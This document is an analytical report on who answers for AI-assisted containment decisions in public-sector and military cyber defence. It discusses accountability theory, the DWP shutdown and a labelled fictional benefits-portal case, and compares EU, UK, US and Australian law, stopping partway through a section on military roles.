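# Accountability for AI-Assisted Decisions in Coalition and Public-Sector Cyber Operations

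## AI-assisted decisions in cyber operations and what it means to answer for them

Public bodies and armed forces run computer networks that outsiders attack every day, and the people who defend those networks increasingly act on advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of them work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks, judges alerts and starts the response. Software has sorted alerts for such teams for decades. Newer systems also propose responses, such as blocking traffic, revoking an account or disconnecting a server. Security staff call these actions containment because they limit an attack that may already be under way. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or a pre-set rule makes based on an AI system's output.

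Containing a suspected attack causes disruption, mostly for people outside the security team. The server an attacker may be using is often one that people need to claim benefits or a hospital needs to look up patients. Disconnecting it stops the service as well as the attacker. If the alert was false, somebody has to explain why the service was stopped unnecessarily, and it is often unclear who. It could be the analyst who approved the action, the official who runs the service, a military commander or the company that sold the AI system. Where allies pool their staff, another government may also have to answer for the decision.

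### What AI does in cyber defence now

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives an overview of current practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates government programmes for Congress, released the assessment on 20 November 2026. GAO staff read the literature, interviewed people in agencies, universities and industry, and convened a meeting of experts over several days. The assessment is therefore more a synthesis of published work and informed opinion than a measurement of how well the tools perform.

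According to GAO, defenders use machine learning and generative AI to analyse network traffic, find vulnerabilities in source code and read through large amounts of network data quickly. Scanning tools with generative AI can take into account newly known vulnerabilities and activity on the particular network. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, adds incident response support as a likely use and cites staff shortages on many security teams as a reason for all these uses.

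Another reason to use AI in defense is that attackers now use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, to run several stages of an attack. GAO describes a February 2026 incident in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to launch a widespread attack, reportedly compromising devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to think, which is the usual argument for letting software propose or carry out the response.

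Experts also told GAO that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. A public body that buys such a tool therefore has no agreed standard for showing, after an accident, that relying on the tool was reasonable.

GAO also distinguishes deterministic AI, which follows strict rules and produces predictable outputs, from nondeterministic AI, such as generative models, which can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Several of its 16 policy options address nondeterministic AI. They include keeping a deterministic fallback for critical security functions, restricting autonomous nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until it has been certified, and requiring human authorization for consequential actions that an AI system initiates. These are options for policymakers to consider, and none of them binds an agency.

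### One decision, step by step

A typical AI-assisted decision might begin when a payroll clerk's account signs in to a city housing office's systems at three in the morning, from a country where the clerk has never been, and starts copying files.

1. *Detection.* Monitoring software compares the login with the account's past behaviour and raises an alert. No person acts at that moment, but two parties have shaped what happens. The vendor, the company that supplies the AI system or the security service built on it, trained the model. The integrator, the person or firm that connects the system to the user's networks and procedures, chose which records it reads.
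2. *Recommendation.* The AI system combines the alert with other records and outputs a proposal, perhaps to isolate the file server, with a confidence score and a few lines of reasons. Someone at the vendor or in the security team has decided earlier which actions the system may propose and how high the score must be.
3. *Approval.* An analyst reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it. Whoever does this is the approver, and the known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. Sometimes nobody approves the individual case, because a named authority has approved the action in advance for stated conditions (a pre-authorised action).
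4. *Execution.* A network engineer, or a program acting on the approval, cuts the server's connections. The integrator's earlier work determines what else stops with it.
5. *Effect.* Tenants find that they cannot apply for housing support. The service owner, the official who answers for the service's continuity as distinct from its security, now has an outage to deal with, and may hear of it first from the public.

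The knowledge needed for a good decision is scattered across these steps. The approver has seen the alert but may not know how many tenants depend on the server, while the service owner knows about the tenants but has not seen the alert. The vendor, or the security team if it keeps count, may know how often the system's proposals are wrong, but that figure may never appear on the screen where the analyst clicks "approve".

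### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People use these words interchangeably, and the confusion does harm after a bad outage. An inquiry into who should explain the decision turns into a search for someone to punish, or people stop looking for causes once a lawyer has advised on compensation.

Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body it answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as public humiliation before a committee.

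Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow. A department that publishes its security logs is transparent, but it is accountable only when some body can question it about the logs and act on the answers. A press statement doesn't make the department accountable either, because readers have no right to question it. This forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or ombudsman, a professional body, or a group of affected citizens with enough standing to demand a reply. Public bodies usually face several forums with different expectations at once, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes.

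Responsibility means having a task or duty, or having contributed to an outcome in a way that others can credit or blame. A person can be responsible without answering to a forum. An analyst who approves a bad recommendation without checking it properly bears some responsibility for the outage it causes, even if nobody asks about it.

Liability is a legal obligation to bear a penalty or pay for harm. It can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy. In many legal systems, for instance, an employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work.

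After a single outage, these can all fall to different parties. A minister who learns of the outage only afterwards may still have to account for it to parliament. The analyst who contributed to it may have to explain it only to a supervisor. The vendor may owe nothing even if it trained the model badly, because the contract excludes such claims. Asking who is responsible and expecting a single name is therefore a poor way to begin.

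### Many hands

Even a question strictly about responsibility may be hard to answer when many people contribute to a decision. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any of them.

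Thompson rejected the two usual ways around this problem. Blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy may single out someone who had little to do with the decision. Blaming the organisation as a whole treats the official who objected the same as the official who pushed the decision through. Thompson instead defended personal responsibility. On his account, an official is responsible for an outcome if the official's act or omission was one of its causes and the official did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, so several people can be responsible for the same outcome.

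The test is attractive because investigators can check the excuses it allows. An official who approved a decision is still among its causes even if someone else would have approved it anyway. Ignorance is an excuse only if nobody could reasonably have expected the official to find out. "I only gave advice" is also a weak excuse, since an adviser can be among the causes of what others do. When the adviser is an AI system, it can neither make excuses nor bear blame, so investigators have to examine the roles of the people who trained the system, set its thresholds and connected it to a live service.

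Bovens considered the same problem from the perspective of the forum, which needs to know whom to call to account. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to answer for everyone, hold every member answerable for the organisation's conduct, or question each person about their own contribution. The last option is the fairest but takes by far the most work, and it depends on records of who did what, which a security team working quickly may not have kept.

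### Matthias's responsibility gap

Thompson's problem is one of too many candidates. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that with learning machines there may be none.

Matthias starts from a condition that most accounts of responsibility share: people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. With ordinary machines, someone always meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who follows the manual can hold the manufacturer responsible for a malfunction. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it interacts with the world, by rules that no one wrote and that people often cannot read. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so neither meets the condition, and holding either of them responsible would be unjust.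 Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Many current systems do not keep learning while in use, so the argument does not apply to them in its original form. But its premise that nobody can foresee a particular output still holds for generative models because, as GAO notes, the same input may produce different outputs.

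The main reply to this argument is that the relevant control lies in people's choices about the technology. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) gives a version of this reply. It argues that whether a gap opens depends on how people choose to design and use a technology and assign responsibility for it, and that no degree of technical complexity makes a gap inevitable. People who put an unpredictable system in charge of something important have chosen to run that risk, and they can answer for that choice.

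Whether anyone is responsible for an AI system's mistake depends on what a person must be able to foresee. If they must foresee the particular wrong output, Matthias is right and almost nobody is ever responsible. If it is enough to foresee that the system will go wrong at some rate, in some kinds of case, then whoever knew the rate and relied on the system anyway is a good candidate for responsibility. We hold people to this weaker standard elsewhere. For example, a hospital that uses a test with many false positives cannot excuse itself by saying it could not predict which patients would get them.

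For cyber defence the reply seems mostly right, at least where a human must approve the AI's advice before it is carried out. It is weaker where nobody has measured the error rate, which is a concern because there are no accepted evaluation criteria. It also leaves cases where there may be nobody to blame, because everyone behaved sensibly and took a known and reasonable risk, but still caused an outage that hurt people. Even then, a forum can demand an explanation, and a statute or contract can determine who pays, because neither accountability nor liability depends on blame.

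### The Department for Work and Pensions shutdown

A British case shows a forum examining a real containment decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected a cyber incident on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. The next morning, DWP (2026) announced that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution and was investigating with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre.

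The shutdown closed key online services for pensions, Universal Credit (the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes) and applications for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, Kelly (2026) reported that day in *DWP cyber attack*. Regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal. Several services were still down on Saturday, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Universal Credit accounts were back by 3 December, when Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might come and go at first.

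Claimants were affected even though payments continued. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, and they could not do so online. The department asked them to come to a jobcentre or had a case manager telephone them. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* offers guidance on missing payments, backdating new claims and avoiding sanctions. Those topics indicate that the people most exposed were those who had not yet got a claim into the system and those who had to report something through a website that was down.

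Several people explained the events to different audiences. The department issued statements on the Friday and the Saturday. On Monday 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took questions from the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that scrutinises the prime minister's work. The Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, addressed the House of Commons. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives the most direct account of the shutdown. In this written answer of 7 December to the Welsh MP Ann Davies, Lilian Greenwood wrote on the department's behalf that it had "followed well-rehearsed plans" and taken the affected services offline to protect the public and minimise any risk to personal data.

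Ministers have disclosed a role for AI only on the attackers' side. Burnham told the committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said that the government was confirming an AI-enabled attack (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street kept to the weaker wording that day. The government had not said which agency made the assessment, so MPs did not know whom to question about it. Nobody has disclosed a role for AI in detecting the attack or in deciding to shut the services down. The case is evidence about how a public body answers for containment, but citing it as an AI-assisted decision would be a mistake.

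Most of the accountability relationship Bovens describes took place within eleven days, as an actor explained itself and a forum asked questions. Judgement and consequences may follow from the urgent investigation Burnham ordered. But the "we" in Greenwood's answer refers to the whole department and does not identify who gave the order or who had agreed to the plan. That level of detail may satisfy MPs when the attack was real and the response cautious. If the alert had been false, they would have wanted the names, the evidence and how long each person had to look at it.

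### A fictional case: the benefits portal

The following case is fictional.

Three allied states jointly staff a security operations centre that guards one state's benefits portal, where residents file claims. The other two are contributing states, which lend people, tools or data to an operation that another state leads. The centre uses a vendor's AI system, which recommends isolating the identity server, the machine that checks who is signing in to the portal. The system's recommendations of this kind are right 28% of the time. An analyst on loan from a contributing state approves this one in 90 seconds. The alert is false, and the portal goes down for six hours, during which 40,000 people cannot file claims.

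The 28% needs some care. It is the share of these recommendations that turn out to be correct, so of every 100 servers that the centre isolates on such advice, it isolates 72 for no good reason. That sounds like a broken product, but a good detector can have a figure this low when real attacks are rare. Imagine a million events, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks flags 990 of them. If it also wrongly flags just one in 400 of the 999,000 harmless events, that adds about 2,500 false alerts. Only 990 of some 3,490 alerts are then real, which is 28%. (These inputs are an illustration and not further facts of the case.)

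A 28% chance that the alert is true also doesn't by itself make approval the wrong decision. Isolating the identity server takes the portal down whether the alert is true or false. Let *C* be the harm of that outage, and *H* the harm that a real attack would do if nobody isolated the server. Suppose that isolation stops an attack completely and the only alternative is to do nothing. Isolating is then the better choice when 0.28 × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *H* is more than about 3.6 times *C*. An intruder who controls the identity server may be able to sign in as anyone, so *H* could easily be that large. But *C* includes the harm to 40,000 people who may need the money this week, and the service owner is the official best able to estimate it.

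By Thompson's test, the analyst's approval was clearly one cause of the outage. The vendor's model was another, as was someone's decision to let advice that is right only 28% of the time reach a lone approver with the power to stop a public service. The analyst is just the easiest of these people to identify. It is unclear whether the analyst had ever seen the 28% figure, or whether the service owner had agreed that an officer of another government could switch off the portal.

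## Finding who is answerable in a civilian public body

When a public body switches off its own service by mistake, the analyst who approved the action is easy to find, but the person legally answerable is usually more senior and may never have seen the alert. Identifying that person takes four steps.

1. *Identify the service.* Start from what the public lost, such as the ability to apply for housing support, and find the body whose job it is to provide it. An inquiry that starts from the AI tool tends to end at the security team or the vendor, and one tool may protect dozens of services that belong to different bodies.
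2. *Find the legal power behind the action.* An official who disconnects a server is normally using a power or duty to keep a network secure. The power to grant or refuse a claim is a separate one, and different officials often hold the two. The documents to look for are the law itself and the written delegation that passes the power down to the security team. If no delegation reaches the person who acted, whoever let them act has some explaining to do.
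3. *Find the official who accepted the risk.* Somebody decided beforehand that the body could live with the tool's mistakes. A signed assessment, a board minute or an approved security plan may show who it was. If nobody signed anything, the official in general charge of the body's risks has to explain why.
4. *Check for exemptions.* Laws on AI and cybersecurity commonly leave out defence, intelligence and national security. Exemption from one law doesn't exempt a body from the others, so each law needs its own check.

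The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia differ most on the third step.

### The EU: management bodies under NIS2

The EU's main cybersecurity law is NIS2, a 2022 directive that sets security duties for organisations in critical sectors. It covers central government bodies and regional ones whose failure could seriously disrupt society or the economy. Each member state chooses whether to include local councils.

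Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's "management body", the people who run it, to approve its measures against cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training so that they understand what they are approving. The measures must cover incident handling and continuity of service, and are partly meant to limit the effect of incidents on the service's users. A rule about when staff may isolate a server fits that description, so the management body can't leave it to the security team as a technical detail.

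Member states must make it possible to hold management bodies liable for breaches, but the threat is weaker for public bodies. Article 20 does not change national rules on the liability of public institutions, public servants and elected officials. A regulator can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of a private hospital group, but not on the head of a benefits agency. Each state also decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies.

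NIS2 gives the regulator a way to get involved in cases of mistaken containment. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, even if no attacker is involved. A public body that mistakenly takes down its own portal may therefore have to report the outage if the disruption is severe enough.

The directive excludes public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Under its preamble, a marginal connection with those areas is not enough for exclusion, so the directive should still cover a benefits agency with a small fraud unit.

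A directive takes effect mainly through national law, and some states are late in passing it. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), still described the Irish law that would put NIS2 into effect as "upcoming" and warned management boards that their responsibilities would grow. In such a state, an investigator has to start from whatever older national rules apply.

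### The EU: why the AI Act rarely reaches security tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 probably doesn't settle who answers for most AI-assisted shutdowns. It has a suitable category, the deployer, defined as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. But the deployer's duties under Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and most security tools probably aren't high-risk. Where the article does apply, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would be very useful after a bad shutdown.

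A tool that proposes isolating a server appears to fall outside the two potentially relevant high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The first is the use of AI by public authorities to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them, and the tool does not evaluate eligibility. The second is the use of AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities, but recital 55 in the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A benefits portal would probably not count as critical digital infrastructure anyway, because the term here covers such things as data centres, cloud services and the internet's address system.

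Recital 55 is strong evidence but not a guarantee, because a recital guides interpretation and cannot override an article. The word "solely" also limits it, so a system that detects intrusions and also controls the cooling in a data centre could be a safety component because of its second purpose. A system's purpose is judged by what the provider states in the instructions and marketing, which gives the provider some influence over whether its customers have duties.

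The exclusion fits containment tools badly. Recital 55 concerns components whose failure could put people or installations in physical danger. A containment tool can also do harm when it works as intended, by cutting off a server. If the server belongs to a hospital, the consequences may be as serious as those of a broken fire alarm, yet the tool stays outside the category. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on the classification of high-risk systems, which the law firm Paul Weiss summarised in July 2026. Final guidelines could clarify which systems count as high-risk, but they can't amend the Act.

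The Act separately excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. "Exclusively" matters here as much as "solely" does in recital 55. If a defence ministry's tool also guards a civilian benefits portal, the Act applies to the civilian use.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it also moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even if a security tool counts as high-risk under Annex III, its deployer therefore has no Article 26 duties for it until that date. Compliance guides that still give August 2026 are out of date.

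For now, then, an investigator in an EU state will get further with cybersecurity law than with AI law.

### The United Kingdom: the accounting officer

Each British government department already has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant), who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. The Public Accounts Committee, a panel of MPs, can summon this officer. If a minister insists on spending that the accounting officer thinks improper or wasteful, the officer can ask for a written direction, and the minister then answers for the decision.

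The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) makes the accounting officer personally accountable for the organisation's cyber risk, including proper checks on its suppliers. The officer must decide how much risk the organisation will accept and make sure the controls work. The officer must also appoint a board member with cyber expertise, a chief information security officer, and a head of digital and information technology. A new Technology Risk Group inside government holds accounting officers to account. According to the plan, this is necessary because responsibilities for cyber risk have been "unclear at all levels of government".

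The new arrangement is clearer, but the boundary between organisational and government-wide risks is still open to dispute. The plan assigns organisational cyber risks to the accounting officer and government-wide ones to the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Among the examples the plan gives are technology misconfigurations for organisational risk, and shared dependence on a major supplier and the widespread adoption of generative AI for government-wide risk.

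Suppose ten departments buy the same AI security tool, and one of them sets the threshold too low and loses a service. That department's permanent secretary and DSIT's could each point to an example that assigns the risk to the other. The department's permanent secretary, as its accounting officer, has the weaker case, because the department chose the threshold and the plan states that departments remain accountable for their own security and resilience. If the vendor had shipped the same bad threshold to all ten, DSIT's permanent secretary would have much more to explain.

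Greenwood's answer on the DWP shutdown left open who gave the order that night. Under the plan, the permanent secretary answers for the department's preparations regardless of who gave the order, so MPs at least know whom to summon about them. Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top still holds if the aim is to assign blame, but it is much weaker against a rule about who must appear and explain.

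The plan requires a senior person for security and another for technology, but the accounting officer's listed duties do not include appointing a service owner for each public service. An accounting officer could therefore meet every listed duty without asking anyone how an hour's outage would affect claimants. This is a serious omission because containing an incident involves trading security against continuity of service.

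The other British text is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would expand existing duties on essential and digital services. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Organisations covered by the Bill would have to notify regulators within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centres, certain digital services and managed service providers (companies that run IT for others) would also have to notify customers who have probably been harmed by an incident.

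The Bill would mostly affect a department through its contractors. For government itself, the Action Plan instead promises "equivalent standards". A minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* that the Bill would also exclude managed service providers that public authorities control, because the government's cybersecurity strategy already binds them. If a private firm runs a department's security operations centre, the firm could answer to a regulator for an outage while the department answers inside government and to Parliament.

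During the Bill's passage, peers debated whether executives should be personally liable (SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). The government also tabled an amendment on 19 October meant to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent similar ones, with details left to later regulations (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

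### The United States: a signature for high-impact AI

The US federal government comes closest to requiring a written record of who is answerable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21.

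The memorandum's strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to critical government services. The memorandum also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact. One item on the list covers people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits and the control of access to the IT systems they use to get those benefits. An AI system that recommends isolating a benefits portal's identity server seems to fall within that item.

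For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. A reviewer who had no part in the development then comments on the assessment, and those comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the outcome of the mission the AI serves. For a benefits portal, that suggests the service owner rather than the security team. The signed risk acceptance is separate from the older security authorisation that every federal information system needs, so an investigator should ask for both documents.

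OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-written rules. The memorandum therefore doesn't cover a fixed rule such as "isolate any server that contacts this address", even though the rule could cause the same outage as an AI system. Agencies that follow GAO's suggestion to keep a deterministic fallback may have one that nobody was required to sign for.

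The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). A security office could similarly argue that the AI's proposal was only one input to the analyst's judgement. That argument is plausible if the analyst consulted other records, but weak if the analyst read only the proposal. An agency that removes a listed use from the high-impact category must document why and must normally publish a summary.

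Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their progress. Some had complied, others had reclassified their uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The signature that the memorandum requires may therefore not exist. If it is missing, an inquiry can look to the agency's chief AI officer, who has to track high-impact uses and oversee compliance. Only that officer can waive a requirement, and must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB.

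M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. US law reserves that term mainly for systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons, and for those that handle classified information. It excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll. A benefits portal is not a national security system, but the security tool that monitors it could be part of one if a military or intelligence unit runs the monitoring. Because the exclusion depends on which system the AI is part of, a civilian service can lose the memorandum's protection even if the service itself does not change. Policy on the excluded systems currently favours speed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo pushed these agencies to work more closely with AI companies. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from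 the safeguards for high-impact AI.

### Australia: the policy's official and the tool's owner

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires each agency it covers to designate an accountable official. The job title is misleading because the official answers for whether the agency carries out the policy, and does not automatically answer for what any particular AI system does.

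The policy's second version, which took effect in December 2025, addresses this by adding accountable use case owners. Each owner answers for one use case, meaning a single application of AI, such as sorting alerts in a security operations centre. The agency keeps an internal register of the use cases that meet the policy's criteria. Someone investigating a shutdown should ask the accountable official for the register, then question the owner listed there. If the agency never registered the tool, the investigator should question the accountable official instead, because the failure was in carrying out the policy.

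Under the Commonwealth's separate protective security framework, the head of each entity answers to the minister for its security, much as a British accounting officer does for cyber risk. The AI policy exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The policy also does not bind state governments, which run most public hospitals and transport.

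### Is disconnecting a server a decision about a person?

The rules so far concern who answers for a service. Data protection law also gives individuals rights against automated decisions about them. If isolating a server counted as such a decision, everyone locked out might be able to demand that a human review it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for consent, contracts, and laws that provide suitable safeguards. The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not alter this article. The amending regulation's full title, as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR.

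Some people will easily meet the condition about effects. A short outage is a nuisance to most claimants, but one who misses a deadline because of it may lose money they need for rent.

Article 22 can apply even when a person is involved in the decision, although it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency produced a poor score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. European data protection authorities likewise say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. A decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 if an analyst approves whatever appears on the screen.

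The main difficulty is whether a decision to isolate a server concerns a person. There is a reasonable argument that it does, because the Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and being unable to claim benefits is a very personal consequence. However, the same passage of the preamble describes measures that evaluate personal aspects of someone, whereas a system that recommends isolating a server has evaluated a machine. The Court has not ruled on containment, but the argument that such a decision does not concern a person looks stronger.

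To separate the cases, it helps to ask whether the outcome would have changed if different people had been using the service. It could have if an AI system revokes the payroll clerk's account because the clerk's login looks unusual. The system has compared the clerk's behaviour with the clerk's own past, which is profiling under the GDPR, and Article 22 may well apply if the clerk loses something important. If the system recommends isolating the server, that recommendation would be the same whoever the claimants were.

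Some actions fall in between because they affect many people one at a time. Suppose the system scores every account for signs of compromise and locks the 40,000 that score highest. It has then assessed 40,000 people, and each has an arguable claim under Article 22. If the security team isolates the server instead, the same people lose access but none of them has such a claim, so the law treats the blunter action more leniently.

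That result is odd, but reading Article 22 more broadly would not fix it. Its main remedies, human intervention and the chance to contest the decision, correct a judgement about an individual. People affected by a server outage have no such judgement to correct. They need the service restored and their deadlines extended, and both depend on the body that runs the service.

In the other three countries, much depends on the wording of the law. The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025, and the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The provision still protects a data subject, so applying it to server isolation raises the same difficulty. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, but only where a computer program uses personal information about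 the individual.

It is also unclear whether Australian administrative law treats an automated action as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel an interest charge. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. On that reasoning, a program that cuts off a server under a pre-set rule may not make a reviewable decision either, unless a statute treats its output as an official's. A legal challenge would be better directed at the earlier choice to adopt the rule.

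M-25-21 avoids most of this trouble. Its definition covers "decisions or actions" that significantly affect access to critical services, even if no one assessed the people affected. This wording suits containment better. However, M-25-21 is only an instruction to agencies, and it provides individuals with human review and an appeal only "when appropriate".

### The four systems compared

| System | Who answers | To whom | What is exempt |
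|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The public body's management body, for security measures under NIS2; the deployer, for high-risk AI from December 2027 | The national regulator, which may lack the power to fine public bodies | Under NIS2, bodies working in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement; under the AI Act, exclusively military, defence or national security uses. Cybersecurity-only tools are not safety components |
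| UK | The accounting officer, personally; DSIT's permanent secretary for government-wide risks | The Technology Risk Group and Parliament | Devolved governments may choose whether to follow the Action Plan; the Bill leaves out publicly controlled managed service providers |
| US | The official who signs the risk acceptance; the chief AI officer for waivers and tracking | Agency leadership and OMB | AI in national security systems; intelligence agencies, from the high-impact safeguards; limited pilots; systems that only follow human-written rules |
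| Australia | The head of the entity for security; the use case owner for the AI tool; the accountable official for carrying out the policy | The minister for security; the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the AI policy | The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community |

The EU and the UK start from the organisation and its leaders, so an investigator can nearly always find someone to question, though that person may have known little about the tool. The American and Australian AI policies start from the particular use. Under them, an investigator can find someone better informed, but only if the agency classified the tool correctly and kept its paperwork up to date. A public body could sensibly combine the two approaches, since nothing in NIS2 or the Action Plan prevents it from requiring a signature for each tool.

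### The benefits portal under EU law

In the fictional case, the state whose portal went down is an EU member. We also assume that a central government agency runs the portal and that the state has put NIS2 into national law.

The shutdown stopped people from filing benefit claims, so the inquiry starts with the agency rather than the security operations centre. The legal basis for the shutdown was the agency's duty to manage the security of its network, not its power to decide claims. The agency therefore has to produce the document that allowed an analyst from another government to exercise the agency's security powers. If it can't, its leaders have a problem that would exist even if no AI had been involved.

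The records of the agency's management body should show which official accepted the risk, because that body had to approve the security measures. If its members saw the 28% figure, heard from the service owner how an outage would affect claimants, and still decided that a lone analyst could isolate the identity server, they can defend that decision by comparing the harm of an attack with the harm of an outage. If they approved a general security policy without asking how often the tool was right, their approval is much harder to defend. NIS2 requires them to oversee the measures as well as approve them, so they can't simply leave that question to the analyst.

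Someone may claim a national security exemption because three allied states run the centre and some of its staff may come from defence or intelligence bodies. That claim should fail for the agency, because it pays benefits and so is not a national security body under NIS2, and because the centre's use of the AI system to guard a civilian portal is not exclusively for national security under the AI Act. Defeating the AI Act exemption helps the investigator little, since the system only does cybersecurity and evaluates nobody's eligibility, so it is probably not high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems would not apply before December 2027 anyway.

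Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't help the 40,000 people who could not file claims. The analyst's 90 seconds might well be too little to count as real human involvement, but the system assessed a server and would have made the same recommendation no matter who was trying to file.

So the management body answers to the national cybersecurity regulator, and the responsible minister answers to parliament. Six hours without claims is probably enough disruption to make the false alarm a reportable incident, and if it is, the agency must report it to the regulator. The regulator can then ask who approved the arrangement and on what evidence. It can also fine the agency if the state chose to allow this when it wrote NIS2 into its own law.

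## Assigning responsibility in a military chain of command

Armed forces defend their own networks, help defend civilian ones and break into those of adversaries. When an AI-assisted decision in this work goes wrong, the chain of command helps investigators assign responsibility, because every soldier has a superior who answers for what happens under their command. But investigators can't tell from rank alone what each person should have checked before acting on the AI's advice.

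Military sources on this question are easy to misapply. The best-known legal doctrine about commanders deals with war crimes, which are very different from an outage caused by mistake. Most writing on military AI is about targeting, the selection of people and objects to strike, so its conclusions need checking before use in cyber operations.

### What each person answers for

Suppose an AI system recommends that a military headquarters disconnect a server that a civilian port also depends on. Forces divide the work differently, but four people usually take part in such a decision.

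The operator reads the recommendation and either carries it out or passes it up for approval. Operators are responsible for following their orders and procedures, making the checks they had the time and access to make, and reporting doubts. They are not responsible for limits the procedure imposed, such as having only one screen and 90 seconds to review a recommendation.

The staff officer prepares decisions for the commander, which here includes drafting the procedure and reporting how well the tool performs. A staff officer who knows the tool is usually wrong and leaves this out of the briefing may have contributed more to a bad outcome than the operator did. Having only given advice is a weak excuse, as Thompson argued about advisers in general.

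The legal adviser is responsible for the quality of the legal advice, including advice on whether the commander has any authority over the port's server. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. A commander may reject the advice but is then responsible for that decision.

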